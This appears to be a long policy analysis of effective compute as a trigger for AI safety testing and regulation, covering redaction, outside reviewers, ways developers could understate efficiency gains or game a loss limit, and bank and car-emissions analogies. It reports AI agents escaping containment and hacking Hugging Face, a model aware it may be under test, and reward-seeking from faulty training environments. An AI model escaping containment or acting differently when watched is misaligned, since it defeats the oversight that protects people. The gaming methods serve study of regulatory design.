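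The safety argument for secrecy is much stronger for the training recipe, including the code, the choice of training text and the settings, than for the results. A competitor that learns a rival's new method is three times as efficient knows that an improvement exists, which may encourage it to look, but it doesn't know where to look. Companies have also been changing their minds about what they need to hide. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their loss curves secret for years, then published them within two weeks of each other, including figures for models they had not released.

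In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), published six weeks before the assessment of Anthropic, Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She writes that scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard questions. Open evidence would also show which evaluators do careful work, and make it harder for companies to choose friendly ones. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. She was pleased with METR's earlier investigation of an incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, and thought its readers could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

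She also argues that competitors would learn from one another's published evidence. That is a benefit for safety techniques, such as ways of monitoring AI agents, but for training efficiency it is the harm that Anthropic wants to prevent, so her case for openness only partly applies here. Her point about judgement still applies, because a reader who can't see the reference curve can't tell whether an evaluator accepted a floor that happened to suit the company.

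Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if that was what it took to get the assessment. He also supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that legislators could read the evidence without competitors seeing it.

### Reviewers with access

Two existing arrangements let outsiders see a developer's confidential evidence. One is confidential review, in which the developer writes a document about risk and gives the reviewer a fuller version than the public gets. Anthropic tried this in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR requested and received further private evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic's current policy requires regular Risk Reports, and METR has reviewed parts of these in the same way.

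Outside reviewers can find mistakes in a developer's evidence. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, which cited a survey of how staff used Claude, and concluded that the evidence did not support the claim that the risk was very low. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the claim because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions that Anthropic had also supplied some results of its internal monitoring for signs of faster research.

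A confidential review can establish whether a company's private evidence supports its public claim. It could have settled whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1.5 or 3.9 times the effective compute of Opus, and whether Anthropic had fitted its curve sensibly. But the reviewer starts from a document the company wrote. Since February 2026 Anthropic's policy has had no fourfold rule, so the company has no duty to calculate effective compute and may have no figure for a reviewer to check.

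Embedded evaluators can ask their own questions. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes evaluators from several organisations working inside the company, with access comparable to its internal risk teams'. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and track figures such as how it divides its computing power. METR's team was the first to get employee-like access, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

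With that access, a team could work through most of the checker's list. It could read the number of operations from the training logs, see whether staff had tuned the old method as carefully as the new one, and have both models scored again on the same text. It could also recalculate the result with a different floor, which takes minutes and would show how much the figure depends on that choice. It would still have to rely on the company's old reference runs, and a team of two or three people might not notice if someone had left out the runs that didn't fit, especially if the company had a reason to understate its gains.

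The evaluators could then tell outsiders what a safety trigger requires while publishing very little. They could write, "Effective compute has risen between 3-fold and 5-fold since the last tested model, on pretraining loss," without revealing any code, data or settings. Readers could also see that the fourfold line falls inside the range, which they could not tell from Anthropic's statement about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under the terms of METR's assessment, however, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, including a sentence like this one. METR could then disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it, but not the range itself.

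## Whether developers would understate their efficiency gains

A company's power to redact matters most when it has a reason to prefer one figure to another. A developer that must run safety tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute has a reason to prefer a lower figure. Training can continue on schedule after a 3.9-fold rise, but after a 4.1-fold rise the tests take staff off other work for weeks, and a bad result may halt the run.

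Anthropic estimates that effective compute grows 35-fold a year overall. At that rate, a developer that reports a sixfold rise as just under fourfold postpones its tests by about six weeks. A company that expects its model to pass gains little from the delay, since it will do the same work later. A company that expects a bad result has much more reason to understate the rise, because the result may oblige it to pause until it has stronger security in place.

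Nobody has documented a case of an AI developer deliberately understating its effective compute or its efficiency gains. In the closest recorded case, Anthropic described a speed-up as less than twofold when it was 1.97 by one of its private indicators. That speed-up was in the pace of research, and METR learned of this because Anthropic showed it the figures. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of honesty, though, because outsiders have rarely had the data needed to detect understatement.

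### Lowering the figure without a false statement

A developer that wants a lower figure doesn't have to invent one. It has several defensible ways to do the calculation, and each can move the result:

| Choice | What lowers the figure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference method | Switching to a newer recipe and restarting the count | A method 5 times as efficient as the one behind the last tested model may be only 2.5 times as efficient as one from a few months ago |
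| Size of the comparison | Comparing the methods in small runs | In an invented case of Davidson's, one method saves 1.1-fold at 10^20 operations and 4-fold at 10^25 |
| Test set | Giving more weight to text on which the model improved least | If effective compute rose 5-fold on code and 3-fold on scientific papers, a mix that is three-quarters papers gives 3.4-fold, and one that is three-quarters code gives 4.4-fold |
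| Floor of the loss curve | Assuming a lower floor | In the made-up example used earlier, 3.4-fold becomes 3.0-fold |
| Steepness of the loss curve (*k*) | Assuming a steeper curve | Using 0.20 where 0.15 is correct turns a 6.3-fold rise into a 4-fold one |
| Post-training | Leaving it out | From GPT-4o to o1, effective compute did not rise at all by loss, but rose roughly 15-fold by a capability index |

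The choices also compound. If the true rise is sixfold, two choices that each lower the estimate by a fifth reduce it to 3.84-fold, so no test is due.

A constant bias does less harm, because a trigger compares two models. If a company's test understates every model's effective compute by a fifth, the ratio between models doesn't change. Switching to a test that gives lower results reduces the ratio only once, because later comparisons have the same bias for both models. To keep postponing safety tests this way, a company would have to keep changing its method, and an auditor could see the changes.

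Too steep a curve is worse, because it makes every rise in effective compute look smaller than it is. With the steepness in the table, the developer would reach its fourfold trigger only after a true 6.3-fold rise each time, which exceeds the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy. The developer would have used the same method throughout and might believe the curve was right.

Motive is hard to establish because most of these choices also have a good justification. A newer reference method reduces the error from extending an old curve too far. Small comparison runs save money. Leaving out post-training is reasonable if nobody knows how to measure it. Developers could also understate their gains without intending to deceive anyone. If staff look for mistakes when they get a higher estimate, such as 4.3, but accept a lower one, such as 3.7, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that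 lower the figure.

### Reasons to report the gains in full

Companies also like to advertise their efficiency. The start-up Magic publicly claimed a more than tenfold gain, and a developer that needs investors has an incentive to do the same. The best-known complaint about a developer's own test results was that they made its model look too good. In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation to a public chatbot ranking, then released a different version.

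Companies' boasts to investors are only a partial check on understatement, because investors and readers of safety reports can be given different comparisons. A company could tell investors that its training recipe is ten times as efficient as the best open one, and write in a safety report that it is three times as efficient as the company's previous recipe, and both claims could be true. But if the first figure had risen fivefold in a year while the second had hardly moved, a reader who noticed could ask why.

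Engineers also need accurate efficiency estimates, because they use them to choose the recipe for a training run that may cost tens of millions of dollars. A developer that wanted to mislead outsiders would therefore probably have two sets of numbers, and the people who produced them would know they differed. This protects well against outright fabrication but less well against a favourable choice of test set, since engineers can use one test for planning while the safety team uses another.

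California's SB 53 gives some of those people legal protection. Covered developers may not punish staff responsible for assessing critical safety risks for telling the authorities about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and forbids large developers to make such statements about how they follow their own safety frameworks. A figure that is accurate but chosen to hide a rise could count as misleading. However, the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, and a company could defend most of the choices in the table on those grounds. The law also does not require anyone to calculate effective compute, so the ban would apply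 to a figure only if the developer chose to publish it or rely on it in its framework.

The largest fine is $1 million per violation. Renting 10,000 H100 chips for six weeks costs about $18 million at the price Heim and Koessler assumed, $1.80 per chip per hour. A company that paused would use many of its chips for other work, but the fine is still small compared with the cost of a delay. Damage to the company's reputation is probably the stronger deterrent.

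Developers also want to know whether their models are dangerous, since an accident would hurt them too. Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet even though its rule did not require a test. A company that finds a voluntary rule too demanding can change it openly, as Anthropic did when it dropped the fourfold trigger in February 2026. Understating efficiency gains makes more sense when a law or an agreement with rivals prevents a company from dropping the rule.

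### When loss becomes a limit

Pachocki's proposal would create a rule of that kind. If developers agreed not to go below a certain loss until they could monitor their models better, a company close to the limit would risk having to stop, a much greater burden than a few weeks of testing. The company would also have an easy way to avoid stopping, according to Kaplan, whose list of methods 机器之心 reports.

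One way to understate efficiency gains is to change how the learning rate falls towards the end of pretraining, which would leave the loss higher. A second is to train the model on another objective as well as, or instead of, next-token prediction. An example is text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in several steps. A third is to leave the test text in a different format from the training text, so that the model predicts it badly for superficial reasons. Kaplan thinks a developer could do any of these without making the model weaker after reinforcement learning.

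He worries about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to aim at it, but he doesn't expect companies to set out to cheat. A worse loss wouldn't hurt a company, while a lower score on a capability index would reduce its sales. The company could avoid that by misreporting the score, though an auditor could catch this more easily.

The argument is weaker for models that a company uses only internally, since there are no customers to disappoint. A developer could also test such a model with a tight limit on how much text it may write while working on a problem, which would lower its index score without changing the model.

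A developer can also change its model's loss by changing how the model splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token because the total error on a passage is spread over more tokens. A developer that wanted a higher loss would use longer tokens. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.75 and a new way of splitting text produces 5% fewer tokens for the same passage, with the same total error. The loss per token rises to 0.79. On the illustrative curve with a floor of 0.6 and *k* = 0.2, the model then appears to have less than a third of its former effective compute, although it predicts text exactly as well as before. Measuring the error per character instead of per token prevents this.

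Ivanov notes in a footnote that, in an extreme case, a developer could train a model never to write the letter Z. The loss formula takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives each correct token, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A single token containing a Z in the test text would therefore make the model's average loss and perplexity infinite, however capable it was. The model would satisfy any limit on how low loss may go, but it would still be an excellent assistant apart from its spelling.

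A trick like that would be obvious, but a milder one could be harder to spot. If a model gave a probability of one in a billion to a kind of token that makes up one in every 200 tokens, its average loss would rise by about 0.10, which is nearly half of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's 0.76 models.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project concludes that a limit on loss would need either good faith or competent auditors. The auditors would read the pretraining code and data, and might briefly train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice the most blatant tricks, after which developers could amend the standard.

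In harder cases, nobody can tell whether a company is gaming the limit. A developer might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps in a passage, because the method works better. The model's loss on next-token prediction would be worse, and the company could truthfully say that it no longer trains for that. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit, which they consider harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case because it rests on a concrete measurement.

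In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. A low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss doesn't show that it is weak. A limit on loss has to treat a high loss as reassuring, so a company could get round it by raising its loss figure.

### Moving the work into reinforcement learning

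Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push work into reinforcement learning, which could happen even if a company reports its loss honestly. Developers could take a smaller base model and train it much more on tasks. They could even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, where a limit on pretraining wouldn't count it.

He thinks this could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model earns its rewards. If one rewards the wrong thing, heavy training amplifies the fault, and the model learns to pursue a high score. Some recent alignment incidents came from faulty environments.

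His numbers come from four models that went through post-training together. Anthropic's automated audits gave each a score for misaligned behaviour, on which lower is better:

| Model, from the smallest base model to the largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The stronger the base model, the better it scored. Kaplan attributes this to smarter base models generalising better from alignment training. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be under test, so it may have behaved better than it otherwise would. The comparison covers only four models and varies the base model, not the amount of reinforcement learning. It supports the view that a better base model is easier to align. To show that heavier reinforcement learning makes a model worse, Anthropic would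 have to train one base model with different amounts of it and audit each version.

Larsen and colleagues see the same shift as a gap in the proposal. They find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that does research better than people, which could then build smarter successors despite the limit. They add that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. Someone could steal the unused methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended.

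A sudden release of that kind would also defeat a trigger based on effective compute. At the rates Anthropic cited, growth in compute and better methods together raise effective compute almost 12-fold in a year. If a company saved up a year's gains and used them in one model, effective compute would pass both the fourfold trigger and the old sixfold buffer at once. Only testing partway through the training run would give a warning.

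### Banks that measure their own risk

Banks have measured their own risk for regulators since the 1990s, so researchers have had time to study the results. A bank must hold capital, money from its shareholders that can absorb losses, and riskier investments require more of it. Houben (2018), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk (Digest Summary)*, explains that regulators usually rely on the banks' own figures because banking is too complex for them to analyze themselves.

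*Banks Next Top Model* (2022) puts the trading portfolios of American banks at about $2 trillion in 2017, or 10% of their total assets, up from 2.5% in the early 1990s. It says a bank that misreports gets lower capital requirements now but faces penalties later if the regulator detects the misreporting.

The usual figure is value at risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only 1% of occasions. *Assessing Financial Model Risk* (2013) gives the formula that the international Basel rules used for trading risk:

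capital = the larger of today's value at risk and λ × its average over the past 60 days

The multiplier λ starts at 3, and the regulator can raise it to as much as 4 if the bank's model performs badly. The regulator checks the model by counting the days in the past year on which the bank lost more than the value at risk it had reported for that day. In about 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce two or three such breaches. Up to four breaches leave λ at 3, five raise it to 3.4, and ten or more raise it to 4.

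A simple calculation shows how well this deters a bank from under-reporting. It assumes that trading results follow a bell curve and that the bank's true value at risk is 100:

| Value at risk reported | Expected breaches a year | λ | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 3 | 300 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 3 or 3.4 | 270 or 306 |
| 85 | 6 | 3.5 | 298 |
| 75 | 10 | 4 | 300 |
| 60 | 20 | 4 | 240 |

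For moderate under-reporting, the penalty roughly cancels the gain. But the penalty comes only after the breaches have happened, and a bank that is short of capital may care more about the immediate gain. For large under-reporting, the multiplier stops rising, and the regulator has to use other powers, such as withdrawing its approval of the bank's model.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2016), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks under-report their risk after losing capital. They counted breaches, meaning trading losses larger than the risk a bank had reported. If banks modelled their risk honestly, a weaker bank should have no more breaches than a strong one, because its reported risk should already reflect what it holds. They found that a fall in a bank's capital led to substantially more breaches in the next quarter. Their 2014 draft estimated that a one-standard-deviation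 fall tripled the number. The under-reporting was worst when the whole financial system was under strain, so the banks' figures were least informative when accuracy mattered most, as the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) concludes.

Using data they collected by hand, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that the risk banks reported differed systematically with the simulation method, the number of days the bank assumes it will hold its investments, and the length of the price history it uses. Banks with little capital tended to pick less conservative methods, and banks that used a less conservative simulation method reported less risk while taking more. All of these methods were legitimate. The banks' modelling choices correspond closely to an AI developer's choices of reference method, test set and curve.

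*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found similar results for loans. It studied German banks that moved their loans onto internal risk models in stages, and compared loans whose capital requirement came from the bank's own model with loans at the same bank that had fixed requirements. The banks' models predicted fewer defaults than occurred, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point according to an earlier draft, and the underestimate was larger at banks that had more to gain. The banks also charged higher interest on the modelled loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk.

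### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

European car makers measured their cars' carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory test whose rules let them prepare the car, its tyres and the test conditions in ways that no driver would. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official figures with fuel records from about a million cars. It found that real emissions were about 9% higher than the official ones for cars sold in 2001 and about 42% higher for those sold in 2015.

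Over those years, the average official figure for new cars fell from about 170 grams per kilometre to about 120, or 29%. With the gap between official and on-road figures added back, the average fell from about 185 to 170, or 8%. Most of the official improvement did not happen on the road, and much of the gap came from practices that the rules allowed.

Volkswagen went further and broke the law by selling diesel cars with software that recognised the laboratory test and turned the pollution controls up while the test lasted. American regulators announced this in 2015, after university researchers had measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads and found far more nitrogen oxides than in the laboratory. The company had sold about 11 million of these cars, and its American criminal and civil penalties came to $4.3 billion.

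The European Union then replaced the laboratory procedure with a stricter one and added road tests for some pollutants. New cars now have meters that record their fuel use. For petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021, the meters showed carbon dioxide emissions about 20% above the official figures. The earlier gap was twice as large, so the tighter rules narrowed it but did not close it.

### How far the comparison holds

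AI developers resemble these industries in the ways that matter most for a binding rule. The company has information that the regulator lacks, the rule burdens companies whose figure falls on one side of a threshold, and experts can defend several ways of calculating that figure. The evidence from banks suggests that companies skew their figures in their own favor most when they are close to trouble, and a developer that fears a bad test result is in that position.

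Under-reporting would be harder to detect in AI. Researchers discovered it at banks and car makers by comparing reported figures with outcomes. A bank's forecast can be compared with its results every trading day, and anyone can test a car on the road. An efficiency multiplier can't be checked this way because it depends on a training run that the company never does.

AI developers have weaker incentives to understate their figures than banks or car makers did, though. A bank that reports more risk must hold more capital for as long as the risk lasts, while a developer whose effective compute grows more than fourfold has to run some tests. Car makers had no reason to report high emissions, because both regulators and customers wanted low ones. AI developers benefit from looking efficient, which gives them a reason to report larger gains. The bank and car maker cases are therefore much closer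 to a legal limit on loss or effective compute than to the voluntary triggers that companies have used so far.

### Rules that leave less room

The most useful rule is to fix the method before the training run begins. A developer would write down the reference recipe, the test text and its weights, the floor and steepness of the curve, and how it will treat post-training, and file this with its board or an outside evaluator. It would measure loss per character. If it later wanted to change the method, it would score the last tested model and the new one with both methods and use the higher ratio, so that the change could not postpone a test.

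Developers should also report a range and test when the top of the range reaches the trigger. In the made-up example, the best estimate is a 3.4-fold rise, but a slightly different steepness gives 4.6-fold, so the company would have to test under a fourfold rule. Greater uncertainty would then mean more frequent tests, which developers could avoid by running more reference models to narrow the range. If the true figure could be 1.35 times the estimate, the company would have to test when its estimate reached about threefold. At 35-fold growth a year, it would test every 3.7 months instead of every 4.7.

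An evaluator could penalise poor forecasts with a version of the Basel multiplier, comparing the saving that a developer forecast from small runs with the saving it measured at full size. A developer whose forecasts were repeatedly too low would have to test at every threefold rise in effective compute, then at every twofold rise. The penalty should keep growing with the size of the error because, as the bank example shows, a penalty that stops growing no longer deters larger errors.

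A fixed deadline for testing limits what a company can gain from any of these manoeuvres. Suppose a developer must test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and at least every six months. If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, a developer that reported its gains accurately would have to test after 4.7 months. Understating those gains, by however much, would delay the test by less than six weeks.

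## Raw or effective compute as a legal trigger

A statute could set the same six-month deadline, but it would first have to specify which developers it covers. The legislature would need a trigger that works for companies whose records it has never seen, including some that would go to court rather than comply, whereas a company writing its own safety policy can choose one that suits its records.

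A legal trigger has to meet six requirements. A developer should be able to tell whether the law covers a model before any duty starts, and at little expense. Two people who measure the same model should reach the same answer, and the regulator should be able to defend that answer in court. Developers should not be able to avoid the trigger by rearranging their work. The measure should also be related to how dangerous the model is.

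Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. They think a law's first filter must be easy to measure early, which for now rules out capability tests and risk estimates. They do not list effective compute among the excluded measures.

### Six demands, two measures

Developers know the raw operation count before a large run but can only forecast the efficiency multiplier. Suppose a law applies from 10^26 operations of effective compute, relative to a 2023 method, and a company plans a run of 2 × 10^25 raw operations. Its pilot runs show a multiplier of 2.5, so it expects 5 × 10^25 effective operations and starts without special precautions. If the method saves more compute at full scale and the multiplier turns out to be 6.3, the finished model has 1.26 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The company learns only at the end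 of training that it should have been securing its computers against thieves throughout. A legislature could demand precautions whenever the forecast passes a third of the threshold, but that would burden the developers of many models that never reach it.

Counting raw compute costs almost nothing, because staff can read it from their logs. Measuring an effective-compute multiplier requires a series of reference runs. Three runs of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations would cost about $0.8 million at Heim and Koessler's price, compared with $7 million for a model trained with 10^25. That expense would be minor for a large company but might be significant for a start-up that only wanted to prove that the law didn't apply to it. The start-up would also need people who know how to tune an old training recipe properly.

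Two people who measure raw compute from the same logs should agree to within the 30% that the European Commission allows, but few outsiders currently have the logs. Ansari found that the EU, American and British arrangements all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Cloud companies already record chip types, hours and power draw for billing, however, and Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as ready to use. Effective compute is harder to agree on, even with the same data. Two careful auditors could estimate the rise from Claude Fable 5.2 to Anthropic's best internal model at 2.1-fold or 7.1-fold, depending on the floor they assumed for the loss curve.

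That disagreement would be awkward in court. Speed limits are somewhat arbitrary too, so Hooker's complaint that nobody justified 10^26 over some other number applies equally to them, but courts can enforce them because the only question is how fast the car was going. A company accused of exceeding 10^26 raw operations would have to argue about chip-hours and utilisation. If the law used effective compute, the company could argue about the reference method, the test text and the steepness of the curve. It could find experts who honestly preferred each alternative, and the judge would have no completed reference run to settle the matter.

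A developer close to the threshold can evade either measure without much difficulty. On the illustrative curve with *k* = 0.2, using 10% less compute widens the gap between the loss and its floor by only about 2%, so stopping just short of the threshold has little effect on the loss. A developer can also stay under a raw compute threshold honestly by training more efficiently. Effective compute counts those efficiency gains, but the developer's choice of measurement methods can turn a true sixfold rise into a reported rise of less than fourfold.

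Effective compute better meets the last demand, though it tracks danger only as closely as the test used to measure it does. OpenAI's o3 has less effective compute than GPT-4.5 when measured by loss, but several times more when measured by a capability index. A legislature would have to choose one measure and accept what it misses. How much the advantage matters depends on how poorly raw compute now tracks capability, and in December 2026 Anthropic provided the best evidence so far that it tracks capability poorly.

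### Most Claude models fall below the American threshold

Kaplan and his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This is much better evidence than an outside estimate because both men work for Anthropic, which has the training logs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes McCandlish's conclusions. He thinks that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than outsiders expected, and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. As AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, progress could speed up further without much larger training runs. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single run. He accepts that publishing the figure puts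 Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, but thinks the issue now matters more than secrecy.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a comment under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Mythos and Fable, the company's two strongest lines, exceeded 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He expects that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 did not. If he is right, the threshold still covers the most capable Claude models but not the tier just below them.

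When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, it scored higher on the company's capability index than any previously released Claude model. If its training took fewer than 10^26 operations, then for a time the American threshold did not cover the most capable Claude model available to customers.

The damage also depends on whether a duty applies to the model or to the developer. In California, if Anthropic has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations, it must publish a safety framework, however many of its other models fall below the threshold. Duties that apply to each model, such as release reports, miss the efficient models below the threshold. Before December, outsiders could not tell how many Claude models that might be.

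The disclosure is strong evidence against setting the threshold at 10^26 operations, and weaker evidence against using a count of operations as the trigger at all. A threshold of 10^25 would probably cover most of the same models. McCandlish did not ask for a law based on effective compute, even though Anthropic had used that measure in its own policy for years.

### What the Hugging Face hack shows

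McCandlish gave an example of the harm a high threshold can do. AI agents from OpenAI had broken out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. By his account, relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left this incident outside regulation.

The hack did fall outside California's law, but perhaps for another reason. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, which need not mean the compute threshold. A break-in that injured nobody could fall outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident even if training the model had taken 10^27 operations. McCandlish's explanation is right only if OpenAI's model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and companies usually keep their training compute secret.

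The example therefore supports a wider definition of a reportable incident at least as well as it supports a lower compute threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, drew a different lesson, telling Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that SB 1047 would also have put duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power.

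### The proposal for 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for the models of large developers. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed safety rules like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, according to クラウド Watch's *AIを作った者が自らへの縛りを求める Anthropic CEOの異端の提言* (2026).

McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, though he cannot see its rivals' data. If so, more of its models lie between 10^25 and 10^26, and a rival whose models already exceed 10^26 would have no new duties. A company is somewhat more credible when it asks for a rule that would mostly bind itself. But Anthropic already tests its models and publishes risk reports voluntarily, so the rule would be less of a burden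 for it than for a newcomer.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, worries about the newcomers. In October he attacked a federal bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him predicting that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", although he allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he added on 30 November that the proposed threshold was about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations he associated with leading models.

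Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure suggested that the comparison was wrong for most of its models, which exceeded the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten, if at all. Sacks's other point still holds. A well-funded start-up can already afford a run of 10^25 operations, and more start-ups will be able to afford one as chips get cheaper.

Anthropic's draft uses the count only to decide who has duties. The government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This is close to the filter Heim and Koessler recommend, which applies a crude measure first and then considers evidence of harm. The federal threshold would also matter to California, whose Department of Technology must align its recommended definitions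 with federal law as far as the state act's purposes allow, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department stopped taking public comments for its first review on 1 June, six months before Anthropic's disclosure.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without people, and a slower pace at the frontier. The law could use a count of operations to decide which companies these rules apply to, but the count could not show whether a company had broken a speed limit, because a company can speed up through better methods alone.

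Some want to keep or raise the compute threshold. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the current thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue as clear and narrow, though it sees room to improve the definition of a frontier model. The researchers who want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 favor the same level that Anthropic thinks American states should move away from.

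### What an automatic correction would do

Instead of changing the threshold by hand, a law could correct it for efficiency every year. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor *g* each year, then after *n* years

new threshold = old threshold / *g*^*n*

Dividing the threshold by the multiplier has the same effect as multiplying each model's raw compute by it, so this is an effective compute threshold that uses the same multiplier for every model.

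President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. Had it included a correction of this kind, three years of it would have given the following:

| Assumed yearly gain | Threshold after three years | Cost of a run that size | Models that used more operations than that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 1.1 × 10^25 | $7.6 million | None of the four below |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^24 | $2.6 million | Falcon 180B, by 2% |
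| 6× | 4.6 × 10^23 | $0.3 million | Also Llama-3 8B and the Commission's billion-parameter example |
| 9× | 1.4 × 10^23 | $0.1 million | Also GPT-3 |

The costs use Heim and Koessler's price. All four rates are defensible and come from published estimates. The choice between yearly rates of 3-fold and 6-fold changes the threshold by a factor of 8 after three years and 32 after five, and it determines whether the law covers a developer that spends $300,000 on a training run. At 60-fold, the highest published estimate, the threshold would have fallen to 4.6 × 10^20 operations, or about $320 worth of chip time.

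The last column is a guide only to size, because the older models used older methods. A new model trained with as many operations as GPT-3 would be far more capable than GPT-3, which is the reason for correcting the threshold. But the correction assumes that every new model uses methods of average quality for its year, so a start-up with poor methods would fall under the law because its competitors had improved theirs.

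The tenfold cut that Anthropic proposes would offset a gain of about 2.15-fold a year since the 2023 order, which is close to the lowest of the four estimates. If the true rate is 3-fold, a new threshold of 10^25 would be out of date by another factor of ten in about 25 months, and if it is 6-fold, in about 15. Lawmakers who cut the threshold once would probably be asked to cut it again.

A legal compute threshold cannot keep falling forever to offset algorithmic progress. *The Closing Window* points out that compute-based control would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A card that performs 10^14 operations a second would do about 3 × 10^21 in a year. A threshold that started at 10^26 operations would fall to that level in nine and a half years if it were cut 3-fold each year, and in just under six years if it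 were cut 6-fold. Well before then, the law would cover more developers than any regulator could supervise.

### Mixed designs

Several designs keep the raw compute count for its strengths and add something to make up for its weakness. The table compares them with raw compute alone and effective compute alone.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Would two measurers agree? | Who slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
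| Raw count | Yes | Within about 30% | Developers with efficient methods |
| Effective compute, measured by each developer | Only as a forecast | They could differ severalfold | Developers that choose a favourable method |
| Raw count against a threshold that a regulator corrects | Yes, if the regulator publishes it in advance | Within about 30% | Developers that are well ahead of the average |
| Raw count, followed by tests of ability | The count is, the results are not | On the count, yes; on the tests, less often | Dangerous models below the count |
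| Raw count plus company revenue | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Rich start-ups that sell little |

A regulator could estimate each year's efficiency gain and announce the new threshold before it applied. Tax authorities do something similar when they raise income brackets for inflation. A statistics office calculates the price index, and taxpayers look up the result. Developers would likewise need no reference runs of their own, and a court would hear one challenge to the regulator's estimate instead of a separate dispute with every company.

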